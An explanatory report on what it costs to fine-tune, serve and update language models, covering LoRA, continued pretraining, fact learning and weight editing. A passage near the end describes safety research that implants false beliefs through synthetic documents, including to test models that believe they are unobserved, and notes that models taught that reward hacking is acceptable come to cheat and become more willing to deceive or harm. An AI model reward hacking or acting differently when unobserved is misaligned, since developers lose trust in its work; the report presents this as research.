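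Frontier developers can easily afford a project of that size. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, cites the company's stock-market prospectus, which shows that it spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends the price of the 70-billion-weight run about every four hours. These totals include the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training alone in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion.

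### Sixteen bytes per weight

Three GPU-hours suggests one chip working for an afternoon, but full fine-tuning of this model would not fit on one chip. Running a model normally takes two bytes of memory per weight. Training it with the Adam method takes about 16:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself.
- 2 bytes for its gradient.
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight.
- 8 bytes for Adam's two running averages, $m$ and $v$.

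Training software keeps a four-byte copy of the weights because each training step changes them very little. Near 0.8, the usual two-byte format can only represent numbers about 0.004 apart, so a change of 0.00001 would be lost to rounding. The four-byte copy is precise enough for such small changes to add up.

At 16 bytes each, 70 billion weights need 1.12 terabytes of memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the job needs at least 14 of them, plus room for the temporary values the network computes during training. In practice, a developer would use two servers with eight chips each, which would finish the fine-tuning job in about 11 minutes. Renting both servers for a full hour would cost $64.

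The obstacle for a small team is therefore getting 16 connected chips and knowing how to spread a model across them. Thinking Machines Lab says full fine-tuning usually requires about ten times as many chips as running the same model. LoRA became popular largely because it removes most of that requirement.

### How LoRA works

Most of a network's weights sit in large grids of numbers, called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

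$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

The constant $\gamma$ scales the addition. $B$ is tall and narrow, and $A$ is short and wide. The rank is the number of columns in $B$, which is also the number of rows in $A$.

At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row. If $B$ holds 1 and 2 and $A$ holds 3 and 4, their product is a grid with 3 and 4 in the top row and 6 and 8 in the bottom row. Training can change any number in $A$ and $B$, but each row of the product will always be a multiple of $A$, so LoRA can't adjust each original weight independently. At higher ranks the product is a sum of several such grids, which allows more varied changes.

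The saving comes from the size of real matrices. One with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds 67,108,864 weights. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold

$$2 \times 16 \times 8192 = 262{,}144$$

weights, or 0.39% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so at first the modified model behaves exactly like the original. $A$ starts with random numbers, and training then adjusts both.

If the same ratio held throughout the 70-billion-weight model, LoRA would add about 273 million trainable weights. Only these would need 16 bytes each, or 4.4 gigabytes in all. The frozen original weights would need 140 gigabytes, the same as when the model answers questions. The total would be about 144 gigabytes instead of 1,120, again excluding the temporary values. The finished set of added weights, called an adapter, would take up about half a gigabyte.

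LoRA saves much less computation than memory. The training software still has to run the text forward through every original weight and carry the errors back through them. It skips only the step of finding each original weight's slope. For a square matrix with $n$ rows and an adapter of rank $r$, the work compared with full fine-tuning is

$$\frac{2n^2+6nr}{3n^2} = \frac{2}{3}+\frac{2r}{n}$$

With $n=8192$ and $r=16$ this is 67%. The fine-tuning job falls from about three GPU-hours to two.

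### When LoRA learns as much

LoRA is cheaper than full fine-tuning, but it sometimes learns less. Biderman and colleagues found that it performed worse than full fine-tuning when trained on billions of tokens of code and mathematics. Thinking Machines Lab found that it usually performs as well when trained on the smaller datasets typical of post-training.

The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models on instructions and worked reasoning, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. They searched for the best learning rate in every condition and again found that it was about ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. On small and medium-sized datasets, high-rank LoRA reduced the loss as quickly as full fine-tuning and to the same level. Low-rank LoRA kept up at first but then fell behind, and this happened sooner at the lowest ranks.

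Schulman and colleagues attribute this to the adapter's limited capacity. They estimate that each weight can store about 2 bits and that memorizing ordinary text takes at most about 1 bit per token. By this estimate, the adapter with 273 million weights could store about 550 million bits. Ten million tokens of fine-tuning data would use less than 2% of that, while the 100 billion tokens of continued pretraining would need about 180 times the adapter's capacity. The estimate is crude, since a model can learn useful patterns without memorizing its data, but it explains why LoRA suits a few thousand examples better than a very large body of text.

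How closely LoRA matches full fine-tuning also depends on where the adapters go. Early users often added them only to the attention layers, where the network relates tokens to one another. In Llama-3.1-8B, this worked less well than adding them to the layers that hold most of the weights, even when both versions trained about 250 million weights. In some tests, LoRA also did worse relative to full fine-tuning when each training step averaged over a large batch of examples, and a higher rank didn't help.

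Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems at rank 1. In the common form of reinforcement learning that the researchers used, the model writes a whole answer and gets one reward, which carries roughly one bit of information. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million weights, more than enough to hold that information. This argument would not hold for methods that learn from more than the final reward.

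Thinking Machines Lab sells a LoRA training service, so it has a commercial interest in the result. But Baseten (2025), a company that also hosts models, found a similar result on a clinical note-writing task. With 30,000 examples, adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning, while ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind. These comparisons measure how well a model learns the new task, not how much it forgets.

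### What a training service charges

A customer can avoid managing chips by paying a service for each token of training. Together AI charges $2.03 to $2.24 per million tokens to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that is the same size as the one in the worked example. One pass over ten million tokens therefore costs about $20 to $22. Training on pairs of better and worse responses costs two and a half times as much.

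Larger models cost more, but still not much by corporate standards. Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, at $32 per million tokens, so the same job would cost $320. The model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case 104 billion. For such models, $N$ in the $6ND$ rule is the number of weights in use, so the job takes only about one and a half times as many operations as the 70-billion-weight example. But the service has to keep all 2.8 trillion weights in memory, which probably explains much of the price difference.

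Longer training examples also raise the price, partly because they require computation that the rule leaves out. The price of training Kimi K2.6, an older model, rises from $4.84 to $15.40 per million tokens when the maximum example length increases from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Prices for the same model can also vary widely between companies. Training Qwen3.8-27B costs $1.05 per million tokens at Together AI and $4.10 at Thinking Machines Lab.

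### Why a private copy is expensive to run

Running a fine-tuned model can cost far more than training it. To produce one token, a chip must read all the model's weights from its memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic for a single user. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second and perform up to 9.89×10¹⁴ operations a second. In the time it takes to read one two-byte weight, it could perform about 590 operations, but one user's token needs only two for each weight.

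Operators solve this by batching, or producing the next token for many users at once. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to everyone's text. By the figures above, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading when there are about 295 simultaneous users.

Two H100s have just enough memory to hold the 70-billion-weight model. Together AI charges $5.49 an hour for each H100 reserved for one customer's model, or $10.98 for the pair. The pair takes about 21 milliseconds to read all the weights, so it can write about 48 tokens a second for a single user, at a cost of $64 per million tokens. If 295 users shared the chips, the cost would ideally drop to about 22 cents. Real servers cost more than this because each user's context also takes up memory and reading time, and two chips would not have room for that many users. Still, sharing the chips shows why companies can sell access to shared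 models so cheaply.

A company that changes all of a model's weights for its own use needs a separate copy, and it can't batch its requests with other companies'. The fine-tuning cost $12, but running the model on two reserved chips around the clock costs about $7,900 a month, even if nobody uses it. The company can lower that cost by turning chips off in quiet periods or by storing the weights less precisely so that they fit in less memory.

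The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the need to process many responses together in a batch to favor large organizations if models start to learn separately for each customer. In a talk transcribed in StationLM's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), he estimates that DeepSeek V3 runs most efficiently with more than 2,400 responses in progress at once. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and such models need larger batches because each token uses only some of the weights. A company with thousands of employees and software agents could fill a batch of that size, but an individual with a private set of weights might use the chips more than 100 times less efficiently.

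Patel makes an exception for LoRA. Since an adapter leaves $W$ unchanged, a server can do the large calculation with $W$ for all customers together and then add the small contribution of $BA$ for each customer separately. Thinking Machines Lab notes that common serving programs already do this. If a server with eight H100s gave adapters half the memory left after loading the 70-billion-weight base model, it could hold about 450 of them at half a gigabyte each. It could keep more on disk and load them as needed. Applying an adapter adds about 0.4% to the arithmetic for each token. Customization therefore adds little to running costs as long as many customers share the same base model.

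### When the base model is retired

When a shared base model goes out of service, each customer has to train a new adapter on another base. An adapter is a set of corrections to one particular set of weights, and a newer model has different weights, often in matrices of a different size.

Training services can retire base models quickly. On June 12, 2026, Thinking Machines Lab retired 19 base models from its training service, including every Llama model listed there, and customers can no longer train or run those models on the service. A customer who has a copy of an adapter for an open model can use it elsewhere, because anyone can host the base model. Together AI still offered Llama 3.3 70B for fine-tuning more than five months later.

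With a closed model, only the owner can keep the base running. OpenAI's customers are now learning what that means. OpenAI announced on May 7, 2026 that it was winding down its self-serve fine-tuning platform, where customers could upload examples and get back a private version of a GPT model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out the timetable:

- From May 7, 2026, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start.
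- From July 2, organizations could train new versions only if they had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will not be able to start new training jobs either.

Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini for removal on October 23, 2026. It has since announced that it will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with all their fine-tuned versions, on January 14, 2027. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 in the first days of that month will be able to use the new model for little more than a week. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but customers can't fine-tune it on the platform. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep an old model running.

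In May, in a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum titled *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer with fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money spent on them would be wasted. Another expected at least six months' warning before a shutdown. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six.

### Why OpenAI is stopping, and who continues

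OpenAI says it is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service because customers no longer need it. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email to developers saying that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better. The email said that prompts had become cheaper and faster than training, and that OpenAI was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Only a year earlier, OpenAI had told businesses that fine-tuning was like having a suit tailored.

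Fine-tuning has probably lost some of its value. A common reason to fine-tune was to make a model reliably follow a format or style, and better models do that when asked. Epoch AI also estimates that the price of running a model at any given level of performance falls at least ninefold a year, so a customized older model soon has to compete with a newer one that is cheaper and better. But falling demand isn't independent evidence that fine-tuning has lost its value, because OpenAI had not let customers fine-tune its best models. According to the forum discussion, customers in May could train versions of GPT-4.1 on examples or o4-mini with reinforcement learning, so they had to give up GPT-5.5 to fine-tune.

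One forum user suspected a shortage of chips instead. OpenAI has not given that as a reason, but every old base model kept running for a shrinking group of customers uses chips that could run something else.

Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Sawers reported in May 2026 that businesses could fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Together AI and Thinking Machines Lab offer it for dozens of open models. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, as arguing that developers had split into two groups before OpenAI's decision. In Voss's account, a few specialist firms, such as the makers of the coding tools Cursor and Devin, train models more than ever, while most developers work on the prompts and tools around a model. Voss and Sawers write for companies that sell such tools, so they have reason to welcome the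 change.

### The bill for one small update

Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers also quotes, thinks fine-tuning works but is losing ground because it is too expensive, risky and slow. The expense can't come from the computation, since fine-tuning on 10 million tokens costs $12 to $22. Even 20 attempts with different settings would cost less than $450.

The data can easily cost more. If the 10 million tokens are 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, and an employee who costs $50 an hour needs ten minutes to write each one, the dataset costs about $83,000. A company could have another model write the examples for $100 at Together AI's price for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is $10 per million tokens of output. Someone would still have to check them, which would add about $8,000 at one minute per example.

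The new version then needs testing before anyone relies on it, and it needs chips to run on. If the update changed all the weights, running the model on two reserved H100s for a year costs more than even the handwritten dataset. An adapter on a shared base avoids most of that expense, but the company will have to pay for training and testing again when the base is retired. The company can keep the dataset, so the examples are a better investment than the weights trained on them.

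## Updating a model's knowledge by further training

To update an existing model on recent events, a developer can resume pretraining on a large amount of new text or fine-tune the model on the particular facts that have changed. Both methods store the information in the weights. How much of it the model can use depends heavily on how many different texts contain it.

### Resuming pretraining

Pretraining usually ends at a very low learning rate, at which new text would hardly change the weights. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Gupta et al., 2023) therefore studied "re-warming", which means raising the rate again, before training a model with 410 million weights on new data. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim et al., 2024) examined re-warming together with a second gradual lowering of the rate and replay of old text,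 and these three steps are still the basic method.

Early experiments covered only a handful of updates, but Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested 113 in a row. They sorted pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, into 114 monthly collections dating from May 2013 to July 2024. They pretrained a model with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then trained it further on about 3 billion tokens for each later month. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs roughly two years apart.

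When the updates used only new text, the updated model's loss on older months was on average 0.082 higher than that of the newest model trained from scratch. Elastic weight consolidation, which ties important weights to their old values, reduced the gap to 0.055. The gap disappeared when half of each update was old text and each update started at a slightly lower learning rate than the last. The updates also took 2.6 times less computation than the seven runs from scratch. However, the updated model had an advantage because by the end it had seen twice as many tokens as the newest retrained one. When the totals were equal, a gap of 0.025 remained.

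The best amount of replay depends on the subject. Replay helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a programming library that dates from 1995, but it made the model worse at PyTorch, a library released in 2016, because much of the replayed text predated PyTorch.

### Six models brought up to date

The models in that experiment were built to be updated. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) instead used six finished open models from the OLMo2, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each one further on web pages crawled after its knowledge cutoff, mainly a 6-billion-token set of high-quality educational text. Training the 7-billion-weight OLMo2 model on that set would cost about $700 at the H100 price used earlier. The researchers then tested the models on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions generated from daily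 news.

Five of the six models improved on questions about events after the cutoff, and the average gain across all six was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. OLMo2-7B gained 0.09 and Gemma-3-1B gained 0.07, while Llama-3.2-1B got slightly worse. Models pretrained on more tokens per weight tended to gain less. This fits the evidence that heavily trained models have less room for new material, although six models from three families are too few to establish it.

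Five of the six also improved on events from before the cutoff. Öncel and colleagues attribute this to overlap between crawls. Only 30 to 40% of the web addresses in each new crawl had not appeared in an earlier one, so anyone who trains on a fresh crawl unintentionally repeats old material. Every model's average score on 13 standard tests stayed within 0.01 of the original, and the largest loss on any one test was 0.06, on common-sense questions. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) likewise found low to moderate forgetting when developers continue pretraining on text from a specialist field.

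These averages combine many gains and losses on individual questions. On true-or-false questions about events after the cutoff, OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 25.3% of the questions and from right to wrong on 13.1%. Across 191 results from different models, datasets and settings, a model lost roughly 0.6 correct answers for each additional one it gained. Some of those losses probably don't reflect lost knowledge, because a model that is guessing between true and false will change some of its guesses in both directions after any training.

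It is also unclear how much of the gain consists of new facts. Öncel and colleagues wrote more questions from articles published after the training data ended, and five of the six models improved on those too, by an average of 0.028. The researchers present this as evidence that the models had not simply memorized pages. But the models can't have read about those events, so they must have gained something more general, perhaps a better sense of how recent news tends to turn out. That probably also explains a good part of the improvement on the other questions.

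Smaller versions of the update did almost as well as larger ones. Adding lower-quality text to bring the total to 40 billion tokens helped little, and scores leveled off in the first third of training. LoRA matched full training if its rank was high enough, which is surprising because an adapter can store so little compared with billions of tokens. This is probably because the model had already learned much of what was in the text, so the adapter had less to store. Results were more sensitive to the learning rate. Gemma's score on the news questions peaked at a rate of 0.00003 and collapsed at ten times that rate, although its average on the general tests was still rising.

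### Why post-training comes last

All six models were base models, which had not yet been through post-training. To get a usable assistant, the developer has to repeat post-training on the updated weights. Öncel and colleagues did this for OLMo2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the new knowledge survived training on example responses. Further training on pairs of better and worse responses strengthened it in OLMo2 and slightly weakened it in Llama.

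Training the finished assistant directly on the new documents would be simpler, but it can weaken the abilities gained in post-training. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 invented news passages. Its score on questions about the passages rose from 15.5% to 40.9%, but its score for following instructions fell from 80.7% to 65.8%. Its score on difficult mathematics fell from 49.9% to 24.5%, slightly below the base model's score. Abilities that post-training had barely improved declined much less. In three of the four models tested, the correlation between how much post-training had improved an ability and how much the new training reduced it was above 0.8. Training on documents seems to push an assistant back toward the base model's behavior of continuing documents.

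Those results are from the learning rate at which the model learned the most news. At a lower rate, the same model scored 36.3% on the news questions and kept its mathematics score at 45.2%. Padmanabhan and colleagues raised the news score to 44.2%, with mathematics at 44.3%, by changing what the model learns from each document. A frozen copy of the model reads the beginning of a document and predicts the next sentence. The model in training must match those predictions without seeing the beginning, which it can only do by storing what the beginning contained.

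Another option is to keep the old post-training and add the new knowledge to it by arithmetic. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call this grafting:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta$$

Here $\theta_{\text{post}}$ is the weights of the finished assistant, and $\Delta$ is the change that training on the new documents made to the base model. Suppose a weight is 0.80 in the base model and post-training moved it to 0.83. If the new documents move the base model's weight from 0.80 to 0.79, the grafted weight is 0.82. An earlier method called Chat Vector, described in *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026), gets the same sum by adding the post-training change to an updated base model.

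Changes learned separately have mostly worked together so far, though nothing guarantees that they will. When Nutter and colleagues used grafting to teach Qwen3-14B five false claims, the model adopted them slightly less strongly than when the assistant was trained directly, scoring 82 rather than 93 out of 100. But grafting avoided 94% of the loss in general ability. It requires the base model's weights, which many developers never publish.

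### Reciting a fact and using it

A major news event appears in thousands of documents, worded in many ways, but a fact that a company wants to add may appear in only one sentence. A model trained on that sentence can learn to reproduce it without being able to use the fact in many other ways.

Training a model on the invented sentence "The mayor of Aldmouth is Petra Quist" makes "Petra Quist" more probable after "The mayor of Aldmouth is". No part of the loss makes "Aldmouth" more probable after "Petra Quist is the mayor of", so the model may answer correctly when asked who the mayor is but fail when asked what Petra Quist does. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023.

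One remedy is to train the model to fill in words missing from anywhere in a sentence. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that this works only if "Aldmouth" is itself among the words the model has to fill in. Even then, the model seems to store the two directions as separate entries. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) found that time to reason helped models draw many indirect conclusions from what they had learned, but strict reversals stayed difficult. Models did best on strict reversals when the original sentence was in their context.

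Fine-tuning on new facts can also make a model less truthful about other things. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by varying how many of the fine-tuning examples contained facts the model didn't already know. The model learned those examples much more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, its tendency to make up answers to other questions grew in proportion. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites later evidence that learning a new answer makes its words more probable even where they are irrelevant, which is one way fine-tuning can cause these errors.

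A model trained on a new version of a fact may also continue to accept the old one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models with 3 to 14 billion weights invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease. They then changed the answers and trained the models on the new versions. When asked for the cure, the models named the new drug. When asked whether a particular drug was the cure, they tended to accept both the new one and the old one. The training sentences did not include the information that the old answer was now wrong, and real news often omits this too.

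A model may partly need practice at retrieving facts, rather than more exposure to a given fact. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found that the kinds of request in a model's earlier training affect how it can retrieve facts it learns later, even when the earlier facts were false or unrelated.

### Twenty facts, one after another

The most direct test of whether a model can keep learning facts this way comes from *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, by O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues at Baseten (2026). They wrote twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B one at a time, training a LoRA adapter for each and merging it into the weights before starting on the next. Most of the facts contradicted what the model had already learned. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C.

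They compared two kinds of training data. "Repeated statement" training used the same sentence over and over in two formats. "Varied example" training used 24 different texts about the fact, which included rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in some practical situation, and contrasts with common knowledge. The models then faced five types of question they had not seen in training:

| Type | Question about Zorvathine | Correct answer |
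|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is its phase behavior? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How would you turn a solid piece into liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Would a container made of it stay solid with liquid nitrogen inside? | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | How does it react to cooling, unlike a normal metal? | It melts |

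Two other language models graded the answers by a strict and a lenient standard. The strict standard required the right conclusion, while the lenient one also accepted an answer that stated the fact without resolving the question. For example, an answer to the container question that only stated that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C would meet just the lenient standard.

When a model was trained on a single fact through repeated statements of it, its scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading. In roughly a quarter of its answers, then, the model could recite the fact but did not use it to answer the question. With varied examples, the difference was 3 or 4 points. Training eight times as long on the repeated sentence did not consistently improve scores on the harder questions. Varied wording helped even when the examples didn't show how to apply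 the fact. Training on 24 different recall and rewording prompts reduced the difference from 27.4 points to 5.4.

After training the models on twenty facts in sequence, O'Neill and colleagues retested them on the first nineteen, grading strictly and leaving out the counterfactual questions. The model trained on repeated statements got 1% right, and the model trained on varied examples got 46%. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

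Other training methods didn't close the gap. In distillation, a copy of the model that has the fact in its prompt acts as a teacher for the model being trained. With the same varied prompts, the trained model kept 13% of its answers correct when the teacher wrote the practice answers, and 27% or 31%, depending on the loss function, when it wrote its own. O'Neill and colleagues also tried forcing each new adapter to change the weights in directions that earlier adapters had not used. This reduced the overlap between adapters, but the model answered about as many questions correctly as before.

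One might expect a well-taught fact to last longer. To check, they taught a model one fact, followed by ten others, and varied the two stages separately. They repeated this for 24 different first facts. The table gives strict accuracy on the first fact at the end:

| First fact taught with | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

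How the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference to whether it retained that fact. Retention depended almost entirely on how the later facts were taught. O'Neill and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that 24 steps on one sentence change the weights more overall than 24 steps on different texts. They did not control for the size of the change, so varied examples may have protected older facts just by changing the weights less.

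Some facts that seemed forgotten had left traces. The researchers tracked the log-probability that the model gave a standard sentence stating each fact. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact under strict grading, but in the median case it kept 69% of the original rise in log-probability. Of such models' wrong answers, 69% contained material from a fact learned later. Asked about Zorvathine, for example, a model might bring up a different invention. This suggests that newer facts were at least partly crowding out the answer. It doesn't show that anyone could recover the old answer, since a sentence can become more probable without the model being able to use it.

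Even with the better recipe, the model's score on 100 unrelated questions in mathematics, general knowledge and formatting fell from 81.0% to 62.3% over twenty varied writes. Each write used text about a single fact, with no replay of earlier facts or general text. A developer who mixed in old material would probably see a smaller drop, but the experiment doesn't measure how much smaller.

### Building knowledge from synthetic documents

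*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) extended the idea of training on rewordings to a small library of 1.3 million tokens. A program called EntiGraph picked out the people, places and things in each document, then had GPT-4 Turbo write new passages about how they relate to one another. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as the originals. Repeatedly rephrasing the library, by contrast, soon stopped helping. After training on the EntiGraph text, the model answered questions without access to the documents, and its accuracy rose 80% as much as it would have if it had been given them.

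Most of that method's cost comes from generating the training text. Generating 455 million tokens would cost $4,550 at Together AI's price for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Training a model with 8 billion weights on them would cost about $60 in computing time.

AI safety researchers use the same approach to make models accept false statements, for instance to test how a model behaves when it believes it is not being tested. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how deeply a model believes such statements by checking whether it uses them in related tasks, maintains them when challenged, and represents them internally much as it represents things it learned in pretraining. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared three methods: putting the claim in a persuasive system prompt, editing the weights directly, and training the model on 40,000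 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One of the claims was that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Both prompted models and models trained on the documents applied such claims widely, even to questions a few steps removed, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens. Direct editing did poorly throughout. Prompted models often stopped asserting a claim when told to answer from common sense and first principles, or when a second model argued against it. Models trained on the documents usually kept asserting the claim, and some argued to the second model that it was true.

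The exceptions were claims that clash with basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell false claims from true ones using the network's activations. The classifiers picked out most of the implanted claims, but missed all of those about events after the model's cutoff and three of five about recent events before it. This is encouraging for ordinary updates, since a model's existing knowledge usually contains little that contradicts a true report of a recent event.

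A new belief can pass these tests and still not have all the effects of an old one. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or cheating on a task to get a high score, as a useful service to developers. The model expressed this view in related tasks and defended it in debate. Jose and Stastny then used reinforcement learning on coding problems that rewarded cheating. Models that learn to cheat this way often become more willing to deceive or harm people in other situations. The models trained on the documents ended up worse than those that had never seen them, even though seeing nothing wrong with cheating might have protected them. A short statement to the same effect in the prompt during reinforcement learning did prevent the problem. Documents also worked when they linked cheating to an ethical stance it had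 no earlier connection with, so they may be better at adding an association than at replacing one.

Training on large numbers of synthetic documents may also make a model more credulous in general, because the documents are full of invented companies and people that it learns to treat as real. Nutter and colleagues asked versions of Qwen3-14B whether various things were real. The original model gave the Tyrell Corporation, the company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of existing. After direct training on documents unrelated to the film, the figure was 53%, compared with 18% after grafting. Putting a marker before every synthetic document in training also removed most of the problem, but the model learned the intended lesson less strongly.

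### Compared with putting the fact in the prompt

When a fact fits in the prompt, putting it there works better than training the model on it. O'Neill and colleagues' original model answered 4% of the questions correctly on its own and 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt. The 91% comes from lenient grading, so it isn't directly comparable to the 46% that varied training retained under strict grading. A fairer comparison uses only the application and composition questions, graded strictly, after all twenty varied writes. The model scored 45.6% on the earlier facts from its weights alone, and 77.4% when the researchers put each of the twenty facts back in the prompt.

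Supplying documents in a prompt becomes less practical as the amount of material grows. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) points out that the documents must fit in the context and that the model has to process them again for every question. A person or program must also find the right document first. Training removes these requirements, so synthetic continued pretraining makes more sense for a library that people consult constantly than for one new price or phone number.

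Slocum and colleagues' prompts asserted things that the model had good reason to think false, and most users would want a model to give way to a sound objection. The tests didn't measure how well a model defends a true, recent fact given in its prompt, so they don't establish that training is better whenever a model has to defend a fact against objections.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) combined the two methods. They trained Qwen3-8B once on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact in a marked section of the prompt before each document. Afterwards, they could put a new fact in that section and the model would often treat it as its own knowledge. On simple questions, the share of answers that treated the fact this way without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training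 on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Most people who want an up-to-date assistant would be glad to have it name its source, so the original model's low figure is not a problem for them. When a user expressed doubt, the trained model backed down more often than models trained on thousands of documents about that single fact.

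## Editing or removing single pieces of knowledge

Further training adjusts a model's weights using gradients computed on new text, whereas knowledge editing starts from a single fact. A program takes a statement such as "The Space Needle is in Paris" and computes a change to the weights that would make the model complete the sentence that way. The change is meant to leave every other answer as it was. If this worked reliably, a developer could correct a model in seconds, without writing a training set or replaying old text.

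### Where a model looks up a fact

The best-known editing method came out of an attempt to find where a language model keeps its facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, using a procedure called causal tracing. They ran the model three times on each of 1,000 factual statements:

- In the clean run, the model read "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicted "Seattle". The researchers saved all the activations.
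- In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which made the right answer less probable.
- In the restored run, they kept the noise but put one saved activation back, and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Such an activation combines contributions from attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. At the end of the subject's name, restoring a feed-forward contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for an attention contribution.

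Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve stored facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's full name. Later attention layers then carry this information to the end of the sentence, where the model uses it to predict the next word.

### Writing one fact into a matrix

To test this idea, they changed one of those layers. A feed-forward layer ends with a matrix $W$ that turns one list of numbers into another. Meng and colleagues treated the matrix as a memory. The incoming list, or key, stands for the subject, and the outgoing list, or value, carries what the model knows about it. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), writes one new pair into the memory:

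1. Find the key $k$. The program runs the subject's name through the model after 50 short random openings and averages the numbers that reach $W$.
2. Find the value $v$. It searches by gradient descent for an output of the layer that makes the model predict "Paris". A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones. This step changes no weights.
3. Compute the new matrix:

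$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v-Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^{\mathsf T}k}$$

$v-Wk$ is the gap between the value the developer wants and the one the matrix gives now. $C$, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, summarizes the keys that the matrix usually receives. The change is a column multiplied by a row, like a rank-1 LoRA adapter, but a formula produces it in one step.

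A memory with two-number keys shows what the formula does. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, which returns every list unchanged. The subject's key is $k=(1,0)$, and the new value should be $v=(0,1)$. The gap is $(-1,1)$ and the denominator is 1, so

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

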